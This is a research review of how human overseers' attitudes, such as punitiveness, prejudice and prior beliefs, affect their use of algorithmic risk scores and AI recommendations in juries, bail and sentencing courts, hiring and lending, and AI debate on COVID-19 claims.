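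A newer instrument, the Pretrial Juror Attitude Questionnaire, divides bias into six parts. According to a summary of the research in Criminal Legal News, conviction proneness had a stronger relationship with individual verdicts than confidence in the legal system or a belief that criminality is innate. Racial bias and cynicism towards the defence were not significantly related to verdicts.

Jurors' attitudes to the particular crime or defence can matter more than their general views on punishment. In *What's in the Box?*, 82 Canadian mock jurors chose between a guilty verdict and a finding that mental disorder made the defendant not criminally responsible. Only their attitudes to the insanity defence were related to the verdict they chose, though their general beliefs about punishment were related to a score combining verdict and confidence.

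*Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* reports a study in which 156 mock jurors considered a case based on a real rape trial. Jurors who accepted more myths about rape were less likely to convict. A model with 12 predictors, including personality traits, gender and education, classified 64 percent of the jurors' initial votes correctly. *Intimate partner rape* also reports that acceptance of rape myths predicted verdicts, along with ethnicity and education. A belief that favours the defendant in a rape trial may be irrelevant in a burglary trial, so a single harshness score for each person would not capture its effect.

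### Results that cut against the authoritarian model

Many researchers have attributed punitiveness to a broader authoritarian personality. They commonly measure right-wing authoritarianism, which combines deference to authority, attachment to convention and hostility to people who break social norms. They often also measure social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. On this account, people who score high on either scale should be more punitive.

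In *The Jury on Trial*, Cotten, Sivyer and colleagues (2025) gave 556 people in an online survey case summaries with ambiguous evidence and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Their model explained only 2.2 percent of the variation in the answers. Right-wing authoritarianism did not directly predict guilt ratings, and people with a higher social dominance orientation gave lower ratings. Only belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve, was associated with higher ratings, as the researchers had expected.

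Cotten and colleagues also found an indirect link, in which authoritarianism predicted the other two attitudes and those predicted guilt ratings. They suggest that this might explain discrepancies in earlier research, including a 2014 meta-analysis of juror characteristics by Devine and Caughlin. The suggestion is tentative because they measured all three attitudes at the same time and the analysis was exploratory.

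The survey also showed half of the participants a sketch of the defendant in a glass dock and the other half a sketch of him seated beside his lawyer. Those who saw the dock gave slightly higher guilt ratings. Based on the reported statistics, the dock explains about 0.8 percent of the variation, more than a third as much as the whole attitude model. Cotten and colleagues also cite work on real juries in England and Wales which found that the nature of the offence was among the best predictors of the verdict.

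*The authoritarian personality model of punitiveness is inconsistent in predicting punishment preferences*, a study of sentencing in six countries, raises a more basic problem for the model. It argues that earlier research relied on vague and biased questions about punishment. In this study, a representative sample instead recommended sentences in specific cases. Their answers fell into clusters, with no clear sign of a single trait running from lenient to harsh. Some components of right-wing authoritarianism were associated with harsher sentences and others with more lenient ones, while social dominance orientation was again associated with less punitive answers.

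These results are consistent with the death penalty findings, which concern a narrower attitude and a vote on guilt. But they suggest that punitiveness isn't a single quantity that a general personality test could measure. A person might readily convict and yet recommend short sentences. An organisation that wants to know how harsh its overseers are will probably learn more from their answers to realistic cases like those they will decide than from their scores for authoritarianism.

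### From a juror's verdict to an overseer's approval

None of these experiments showed people a recommendation from an AI. Jurors hear evidence and form a verdict, whereas overseers start from a decision that software has proposed. A criminal charge is in one sense a proposal too, but jurors must presume innocence, while an organisation that buys a risk tool usually wants its staff to take the output seriously. Jurors also hear a lawyer argue against the charge, whereas an overseer may hear nobody argue against the AI's recommendation.

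Thompson and colleagues suggest that an attitude is likely to influence a decision without the person noticing when the attitude comes with a way of seeing the situation, the situation is ambiguous, the person must choose between clear options, and the standard for choosing is vague.

A bail decision can easily meet all four conditions, but a recommendation may weaken some of them. A risk estimate makes the case less ambiguous to an overseer who trusts it, and a published cut-off such as Kentucky's makes the standard less vague. Approving a recommendation is also close to abstaining, because the overseer can let the proposed decision take effect without forming a view of the case. Jurors don't have that option, and neither does a rater who must say which of two answers is better, with only loose guidance on what "better" means.

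Under the log-odds formula, advice that two overseers both trust would remove much of the effect of their different readings of a file in clear cases, and less of it in close ones. Suppose they put a defendant's risk at 0.6 and 0.4, and both detain anyone they put at 0.5 or above. Without advice, only the first would detain the defendant. If both give half the weight to an AI estimate of 0.2, their final estimates are 0.38 and 0.29, and both release the defendant. If the AI's estimate is 0.5, their final estimates are 0.55 and 0.45, and they still disagree.

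Mock jurors are also lay people whose verdicts affect nobody, while many overseers are professionals with training, colleagues and a reputation to protect. This might weaken the effect of overseers' dispositions or push them all in one direction, as with judges who fear blame for releasing someone.

Cowan and colleagues also chose their homicide trial partly because it allowed several plausible verdicts. Almost everyone would agree on many of the cases in an ordinary caseload, so the 25-point gap in that trial is probably larger than the average gap between overseers who differ in the same attitude.

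## Lenient and severe judges with algorithmic risk scores

Bail judges are professionals who decide hundreds of real cases, so studying their decisions avoids the main weaknesses of mock-jury experiments. In some courts, the case file also includes a risk score. But researchers cannot control the evidence in these cases. Normally only one judge rules on each defendant, and nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The better court studies are designed mainly to solve these two problems.

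### How case assignment reveals severity

In some courts, defendants go before whichever judge is on duty. Over several hundred cases, judges who work the same kinds of shift see roughly the same mix of defendants. If one judge releases 75 percent and another 95 percent, most of the gap must come from the judges, and these studies measure that gap as severity.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this design to a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where judges rotate through a court that runs day and night. Some judges work mainly days and others nights or weekends, so the researchers compared judges only within the same shifts and periods. They also checked that defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ from judge to judge. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

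Every judge received the same kind of report, which scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so two judges with the same defendant would have had almost the same information.

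Judges' release rates still ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent. Some of that spread is chance, since the rates of judges with few cases are noisy. The city had also used a risk tool since the mid-2000s, so the data cannot show whether judges differed more before then. But judges clearly differed widely in severity despite the shared recommendation.

None of the court studies described here gave judges a questionnaire about punitiveness and then observed which recommendations they approved. Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges, but asked which facts about a defendant mattered when they set bail. The studies therefore infer severity from judges' decisions, which, like override rates, do not show why a judge is strict. Measured severity also depends partly on defendants' money, because the researchers counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail after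 failing to pay bail.

### Separating severity from skill

A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if the judge predicts risk perfectly well. Comparing judges' failure rates directly would therefore confuse leniency with poor judgment. Angelova and colleagues avoid this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

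difference = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate).

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested for a new crime (the researchers call either one misconduct). If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the researchers set the algorithm's cut-off so that it would also release 80 percent. Any remaining difference in M comes from which defendants the judge and the algorithm choose to release.

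Suppose the algorithm would have a misconduct rate of 10 percent if it released the safest 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 percent if it released the safest 90. A lenient judge who releases 90 and has a rate of 14 percent ranks defendants as well as the algorithm does. A strict judge who releases 70 and has the same rate does 4 percentage points worse than the algorithm, so the strict judge is choosing worse even though both judges have the same misconduct rate.

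To calculate the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers needed outcomes for some defendants whom judges had jailed. Because defendants were randomly assigned, all the judges drew from the same pool, and the misconduct rate of a judge who released everyone would be the rate for the whole pool. No judge released everyone, so the researchers plotted the 62 judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk-score cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each level of leniency.

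On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though that share is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The finding that so many judges do worse than a lottery depends on an estimate that the misconduct rate would be 14.7 percent if the court released everyone. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent. If both figures are right, the judges jailed people who were, on average, slightly safer than those they released. But the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the comparison with a lottery is much less secure than the comparison with the algorithm.

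The main result depends heavily on the extended line. If the researchers ignored random assignment and assumed the best or worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for extreme assumptions about the few defendants beyond it. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

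Another objection is that judges may have different aims from those built into the algorithm. A judge who tolerates missed court dates to prevent violence would look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally. However, when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Bail judges in this city are also legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, so there is less room for legitimate differences in aims than at sentencing.

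Severity was largely unrelated to skill, and the judges who predicted well were spread evenly across the range of release rates. They also resembled the others in political affiliation, experience and demographics, and overrode the algorithm about as often. Only a history in law enforcement had a statistically significant link to skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group, with a standard error of 12 points. This is a weak basis for choosing judges, because the researchers tested several characteristics and found only this one clear link.

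The data also contradict monotonicity, a common assumption in judge-assignment studies that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would detain, plus some others. If it held here, lenient judges would have released the same people as strict ones along with some riskier defendants, and their misconduct rates would have been higher. But misconduct did not rise with the release rate, so strict and lenient judges disagreed about who was dangerous as well as about how much danger to accept.

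### How the better judges used their discretion

The more skilled judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way as the less skilled judges. Both groups released people at nearly the same rates at every risk score and gave similar weight to factors such as probation and drug charges. To find out how the groups differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. The more skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that information the algorithm didn't use helped the first group and misled the second.

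Some of that information was in the pretrial report. At the same risk score, less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was very informative about risk. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose file listed an aggravating factor, though those facts helped predict misconduct. These judges therefore erred in both directions, and more leniency alone would not have corrected their errors.

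*Man and machine* reports that judges in the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. A serious charge is the first thing a judge sees, and judges may give it too much weight.

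Recent events can also make a judge temporarily more severe. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then recovered. Among less skilled judges the fall was 5.6 points, while skilled judges showed no detectable change. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. The extra detentions were mainly of people the algorithm had recommended for release, and misconduct did not measurably decrease.

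The burst of severity is temporary, but a judge's tendency to react that way may be a stable trait. An audit that looked only at a judge's average release rate would miss that tendency.

### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Judges may lawfully consider more than risk at sentencing, so it is harder to call a departure from a score a mistake. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002. It scored people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud felonies for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. For those with low scores, it recommended diversion, which usually meant probation or a shorter jail term.

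Judges followed that recommendation in only 44 percent of cases, but it still had some influence. Defendants who just missed the cut-off for diversion were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those who just qualified, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. However, incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not fall overall, because judges apparently became harsher with defendants who did not receive the recommendation. There was also no reliable evidence that reoffending fell.

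Age accounts for part of the gap between the scores and the sentences. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the 9 points for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac see this as a difference in aims, since courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes. They also built their own prediction of reoffending and found no sign that judges departed from the official score because they had spotted risks it didn't capture.

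Random assignment shows how judges differ from one another, but detecting a leniency that most of them shared required an outside standard, which the tool's recommendations provided here.

Judges also used their discretion in a less defensible way. Among people with high scores, they were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Differences in culpability don't obviously explain this gap.

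In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said that they always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38 percent relied mainly on their own experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Stevenson and Doleac estimated each judge's response to the tool from how sharply the judge's decisions changed at the diversion cut-off. Among the judges who appeared to respond most, the racial gap in incarceration grew by about 4 percentage points after the tool was introduced, but the researchers found no such increase statewide.

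They also looked for a link between a judge's general severity and how strongly the judge responded to the score, but the results were not robust enough for them to report. This is the most direct check in the court research of whether severe judges use risk scores differently, and it does not support the idea that they do. The test is weak, however, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. Prosecutors also shaped many of the sentences through plea agreements, so a judge's measured response partly reflects prosecutors' decisions.

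The tool's effect at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and was usually indistinguishable from zero after that. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* describes a similar decline in Kentucky, where a 2018 evaluation found that judges' use of the state's pretrial tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support waned. Take-up also varied between regions of Kentucky, and Stevenson and Doleac note that this variation largely explains why racial disparities grew after the state adopted risk assessment. A study done soon after a tool's launch may therefore overstate its lasting effect on judges, and a state average may describe few of its judges.

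### Citing the score when it helps

Court records show whether a judge's decision matched a recommendation, but not how the judge used it. Esthappan's interviews with judges and 50 hours of observation in one of their courts provide some of that information. Judges often began hearings by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided the day's decisions. They cited the score when it supported the outcome, but when it did not, they habitually said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

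One judge, whom Esthappan calls Miller, advised following the tool when it agreed with a plan to release someone without conditions, reasoning that it drew on far more data than a judge's gut feeling. For other cases, Miller compared the score to the lines on a road, which a driver should normally stay within but must sometimes cross. Another judge, called Williams, found scores useful mainly when they were very high or very low. Many judges relied on their own moral views of particular charges to decide when a score deserved attention.

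This is selective adherence, and Esthappan concludes that it mostly served to justify punitive decisions, which fits the one-sided public scrutiny that the judges described. But it could also justify leniency. A judge called Hall admitted citing scores to defend a bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have protected judges in this way on a larger scale. It could raise the maximum recommended sentence for people with higher scores but could not lower anyone's. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Like Albright in Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the tool shielded lenient judges from blame, and several judges had told them so. If so, fear of blame had made earlier sentences somewhat harsher, and a punitive-looking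 tool reduced that fear.

The interviews cannot show how common selective citation is or whether punitive judges do it more often. Esthappan had no separate measure of each judge's severity, and a judge may cite a score in court without having relied on it.

### The randomized trial

Most of this research compares judges or periods that might differ in other ways. *Man and machine* reports the first randomized field trial of a risk tool in court, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges saw the assessment only in randomly selected cases. The researchers compared how often judges were too harsh with people who would not have reoffended and too lenient with people who did.

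Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but neither kind of error changed significantly. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups. The follow rate was higher than Virginia's 44 percent, but it includes every case in which a judge would have made the same decision without the tool, so it is poor evidence that the tool influenced decisions.

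The trial compared cases with and without the assessment, and its main result does not separate severe judges from lenient ones. An average effect near zero could mean that the assessment changed few decisions, or that it improved some and worsened others. The result rules out a large overall improvement from giving judges this assessment.

The trial also allowed a comparison between the tool and judges working without it. The judges could impose a signature bond, which requires no payment in advance, or a small or large cash bond. The tool's recommendations misclassified more people than the judges' own decisions did, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. This is close to the opposite of the mid-Atlantic result, though the tool, the judges and the choice they faced were all different.

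### Limits on overrides

If most overrides make decisions worse, a court might allow fewer of them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm choose whom to release, while keeping each judge's release rate the same, would prevent about 300 instances of misconduct a year in the judges' city. This change would correct poor predictions but leave each judge as severe or lenient as before.

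Making the tool's actual recommendations binding would go further, because every judge would then have the same cut-off. The tool recommended release in about 84 percent of cases and judges released 83 percent, so the court as a whole would jail about as many people as it does now. But the judges who now release 70 and 95 percent of defendants would converge, so strict judges would release more people and lenient judges fewer. Whoever set the tool's cut-off would alone decide how much risk to accept.

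A milder approach is to discourage overrides, for example by requiring written reasons or auditing departures. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can change policy without a meaningful penalty for ignoring them. In Virginia, judges had to give written reasons for sentences outside the guidelines, and about 80 percent of felony sentences complied. The diversion recommendation added an alternative to the sentences that already complied, so judges could ignore it without explanation, and most did. The two figures cover different sets of cases, but the contrast fits the view that small deterrents affect judges' decisions.

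Penalizing overrides also discourages good ones, as McLaughlin and Spiess warn. In a court with an unduly harsh tool, a penalty would therefore make the court harsher. This is a practical concern, because making the recommendations binding in the Public Safety Assessment trial would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

A rule that binds every judge to the algorithm would also lose the advantage of the mid-Atlantic judges who predicted well. At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the less skilled group's rate was 3.5 points above it. Giving up the skilled judges' advantage to remove the other group's errors may be worthwhile when one judge in ten is skilled, but a court would have to measure both groups to know.

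Strict compliance has a further drawback where the law recognises aims besides risk. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, rather than the 4 points by which it rose after the tool was introduced. In the 2024 version of their study, they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. *Man and machine* adds that the simulation also implied slightly more reoffending. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much youth should count in a defendant's favour, which measures of predictive accuracy can't determine.

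A court that wanted to restrict only the judges whose overrides do harm could not identify them by how often they override, because the skilled and less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city did so at similar rates. A cap on overrides would restrict both groups alike. Past results are a better guide. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, they warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably. An organisation with fewer decisions per overseer, or no record of how those decisions turned out, would struggle to do as well.

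Restricting which kinds of cases people decide may be more workable than restricting who decides them. *Man and machine* describes a 2024 study by Rambachan, which used the same bail data as Kleinberg and colleagues and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where the errors occurred gave better results than leaving their decisions in place. When the algorithm replaced all their decisions, whether the results were better depended on how one weighs the harm of detention against the harm of misconduct.

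## Ideology, group preference and prior belief

The judges Esthappan interviewed cited the risk score when it supported their decision, but it was unclear whether they had relied on it. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving similar people the same case with different recommendations, or with none, and measuring how much each recommendation changes their decisions. Researchers have done this with civil servants, recruiters, bankers and people checking factual claims.

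### When following advice counts as selective adherence

Selective adherence means favouring advice that fits one's own views. Agreement with the AI is not enough to establish it, because some people would have chosen the same answer without the advice.

Suppose a hiring manager prefers local applicants. When a local applicant and an outsider are closely matched, she picks the local one 60 percent of the time and the outsider 40 percent. An AI then starts recommending one applicant from each pair, which makes her 10 percentage points more likely to pick that applicant. She now follows 70 percent of the recommendations for local applicants and 50 percent of those for outsiders, even though both kinds influence her equally.

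A second manager has the same preference, but welcome recommendations move him by 15 points and unwelcome ones by 5. He therefore follows 75 percent of recommendations for locals and 45 percent of those for outsiders. His record looks much like hers, and the 60 percent baseline is needed to see that only he is selective. If the AI recommends locals and outsiders equally often, she still picks locals 60 percent of the time, while he picks them 65 percent of the time. Selective adherence can therefore make an even-handed AI strengthen a person's bias.

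Giving less weight to unwelcome advice is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an overseer is 80 percent sure that a claim is true. She thinks a fact-checking tool is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or worthless (right half the time). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tool is good rises from 50 to 60 percent if it agrees with her and falls to 34 percent if it disagrees, so she should trust it less when it disagrees.

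That reasoning applies when advice conflicts with her beliefs about the facts, but not when it conflicts only with her wishes. It also depends on where the 80 percent came from. If it came from a prejudice, she will rate a good tool too low for contradicting it.

### Civil servants and a stereotyped teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence in three experiments published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

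The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. People may therefore accept an AI's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, much as they would a colleague's.

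For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to real overseers. This time they found no selective adherence. However, they ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination, or they may differ from the public in training and professional norms. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If the scandal was the reason, selective adherence could return as memories fade.

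These experiments varied the teacher's background, so they measured how people respond to a stereotype on average. They provide less evidence about whether prejudiced people respond more strongly than others, because testing this requires measuring each person's preferences.

### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre made such a measurement. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times.

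The applicants were real people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return. Recruiters earned slightly more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and bankers if the person had returned more money.

Before choosing, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they favoured and how much each characteristic mattered. Sixty percent preferred Germans to Italians, though people in each country tended to favour their own nationality. Gender preferences were almost evenly split, with 51 percent preferring men.

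The researchers then randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

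This warning made no detectable difference, as participants followed the two AIs equally often. They did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The grades still changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also produced discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Overseers had been warned about the discriminatory AI and were free to ignore it, but they did not cancel out its bias.

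Gaudeul and colleagues write in their conclusion that participants overrode the fair AI in favour of the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. But in their abstract they write that participants' choices were equally responsive to their own preferences with and without an AI.

The results support the abstract. The researchers plotted people's choices against their stated preferences, with a separate line for each of the three groups. All three lines sloped upwards, so preferences mattered, but the lines were parallel. If people who preferred men had followed the generic AI's advice while people who preferred women had ignored it, their choices would have differed more, and the line for the group given that advice would have been steeper.

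The conclusion can still be true in the weaker sense that applies to the first hiring manager, because someone who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that prefers men. But the experiment gives no evidence that the AI had more influence on such a person. It also counts against the researchers' initial worry that biased people might use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

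This evidence against selective adherence is limited because participants relied so little on the AI that it had little opportunity to amplify anyone's preferences. An AI that people trusted more might do so. Earlier research that Gaudeul and colleagues cite did find selective reliance. In a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, for example, officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. This could be the reasonable discounting described earlier rather than prejudice.

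The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The employer's instructions might affect what such recruiters approve more than their personal preferences do, though 13 volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is.

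### Résumé screening and implicit bias

American participants followed a biased AI much more closely in a study of résumé screening. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers discarded any decision that included that person, so every remaining decision favoured one racial group by two to one.

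Participants first chose candidates without an AI and then with simulated recommendations, which ranged from balanced to completely one-sided. The table shows the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. The last column is the model's estimate of how often participants picked more white candidates than other candidates.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
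|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants almost exactly reproduced a moderate bias, whichever group it favoured. They resisted a severe bias a little, but still followed it about nine times in ten.

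Wilson and colleagues also measured each participant's own racial attitudes with an implicit association test and a questionnaire. The test records how quickly people sort words and pictures when different categories share a key. People are said to associate white people with high status if they sort faster when white faces share a key with high-status words than when Black faces do. The average associations were small, between 0.26 and 0.47 standard deviations depending on the comparison group. On the questionnaire, participants on average rated white people as far more competent than Black and Hispanic people, but only slightly more competent than Asian people.

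Neither implicit associations nor explicit beliefs helped to predict whom participants chose. The researchers started with a model that included all the candidate predictors and removed those that did not improve its fit. They removed both of these measures, along with hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring. Allowing each participant a consistent leaning did not significantly improve the model either.

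The study's design made it likely that the AI's bias would appear to matter a great deal and the overseer's hardly at all. Participants had to choose among four equally good candidates, so the AI's recommendation was often the only reason to prefer one over another. Participants were also even-handed on average without the AI, so there may have been little personal bias to detect. And with about three usable decisions per person, the study had little chance of finding a stable leaning in anyone. Wilson and colleagues treat their exploratory analysis of personal traits as a guide to what to study next.

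Participants who considered the AI's recommendations good or important tended to follow them more. But even those who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Overseers' own answers about whether they rely on a tool may therefore be unreliable.

Half of the participants took the implicit association test before screening résumés, and the other half took it after. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by up to 13 percent. Task order had a significant overall effect that differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the specific comparisons was significant, so the result is weak support for using such a test as training.

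By contrast, the professionals in the European experiment picked the better-graded applicant only slightly more often than chance. Their applicants also differed in education, income, age and interview score, which gave them other reasons to choose, and they had money at stake and professional experience to draw on. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered. But advice plausibly moves people most when they see little else to separate the options, and the threshold model predicts the same for close cases.

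### COVID-19 claims with one adviser or two

Overseers who check facts may have firm beliefs about the subject and no way to verify what the AI tells them. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its supporters hope each AI will expose the other's false or weak arguments, so that the person can reach the truth without being an expert.

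Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true or false. The researchers chose 121 claims that seemed difficult for non-experts from a set that experts had checked against scientific articles.

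Each participant first gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time. The AIs could cite sources, including unreliable ones, but participants could not read them. Participants then answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

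| Participants | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Participants' accuracy was 10 percentage points higher after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, a statistically significant difference. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream participants, which was also significant, and 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not (p = 0.2). A figure caption in the paper contradicts the main text by giving the sceptics' result as significant. The main text must be right, because with about 220 sessions in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of 4.7 points.

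Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream participants and sceptics. Its advantage over a single adviser was three times as large for mainstream participants because the single adviser made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

The main reason is how the two groups reacted to wrong advice. When participants started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, mainstream participants gave it up in 60 percent of sessions and sceptics in 39 percent. When the adviser was right and the participant wrong, the two groups changed their minds at similar rates, 78 and 72 percent. The sceptics in this sample may have been warier of a confident adviser, which helps when the adviser is wrong half the time. Each percentage is based on 40 to 76 sessions, so this explanation is tentative.

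These figures also bear on selective adherence. Participants ended up agreeing with the single adviser in 86 percent of sessions where the adviser had supported their first answer, and in 60 percent where the adviser had opposed it. As with the first hiring manager, this gap doesn't show that welcome advice had more influence, since most people would presumably have kept their answer without any advice. The 60 percent is more informative because it shows that most participants gave way when the adviser disagreed, including half of those whose first answer had been right, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance.

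### What the regressions show about belief and politics

Rahman and colleagues also fitted regression models that account for repeated judgments by the same person. With a single adviser, mainstream participants' odds of answering correctly were 0.70 times those of sceptics (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10, p = 0.11). With debate, the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71, p = 0.66). They interpret this as a sign that debate makes the two belief groups similarly accurate.

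The two ratios support that interpretation only if they differ by more than chance would explain. In the third model, which tested this difference, the ratio with debate was 1.55 times the ratio with a single adviser, but the interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). The data are therefore compatible with debate greatly changing the role of prior belief or not changing it at all.

The study can't show whether liberals and conservatives respond differently to an AI's arguments. The statistical model for the single adviser included whether a participant was conservative, liberal or moderate, but only as a control, and Rahman and colleagues report no estimate of its effect. The model for debate replaced politics with whether the person lived in an urban, suburban or rural area, because that fitted the data better. Beliefs about COVID-19 are related to politics in the United States, but a conservative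 who trusts vaccines would count as mainstream in this study.

### Whether debate corrects for prior belief

Before hearing any arguments, sceptics in the debate condition were only 2.2 points less accurate than mainstream participants, so there was little bias for debate to correct. Debate made both groups more accurate, but the gap between them barely changed, at 2.1 points afterwards.

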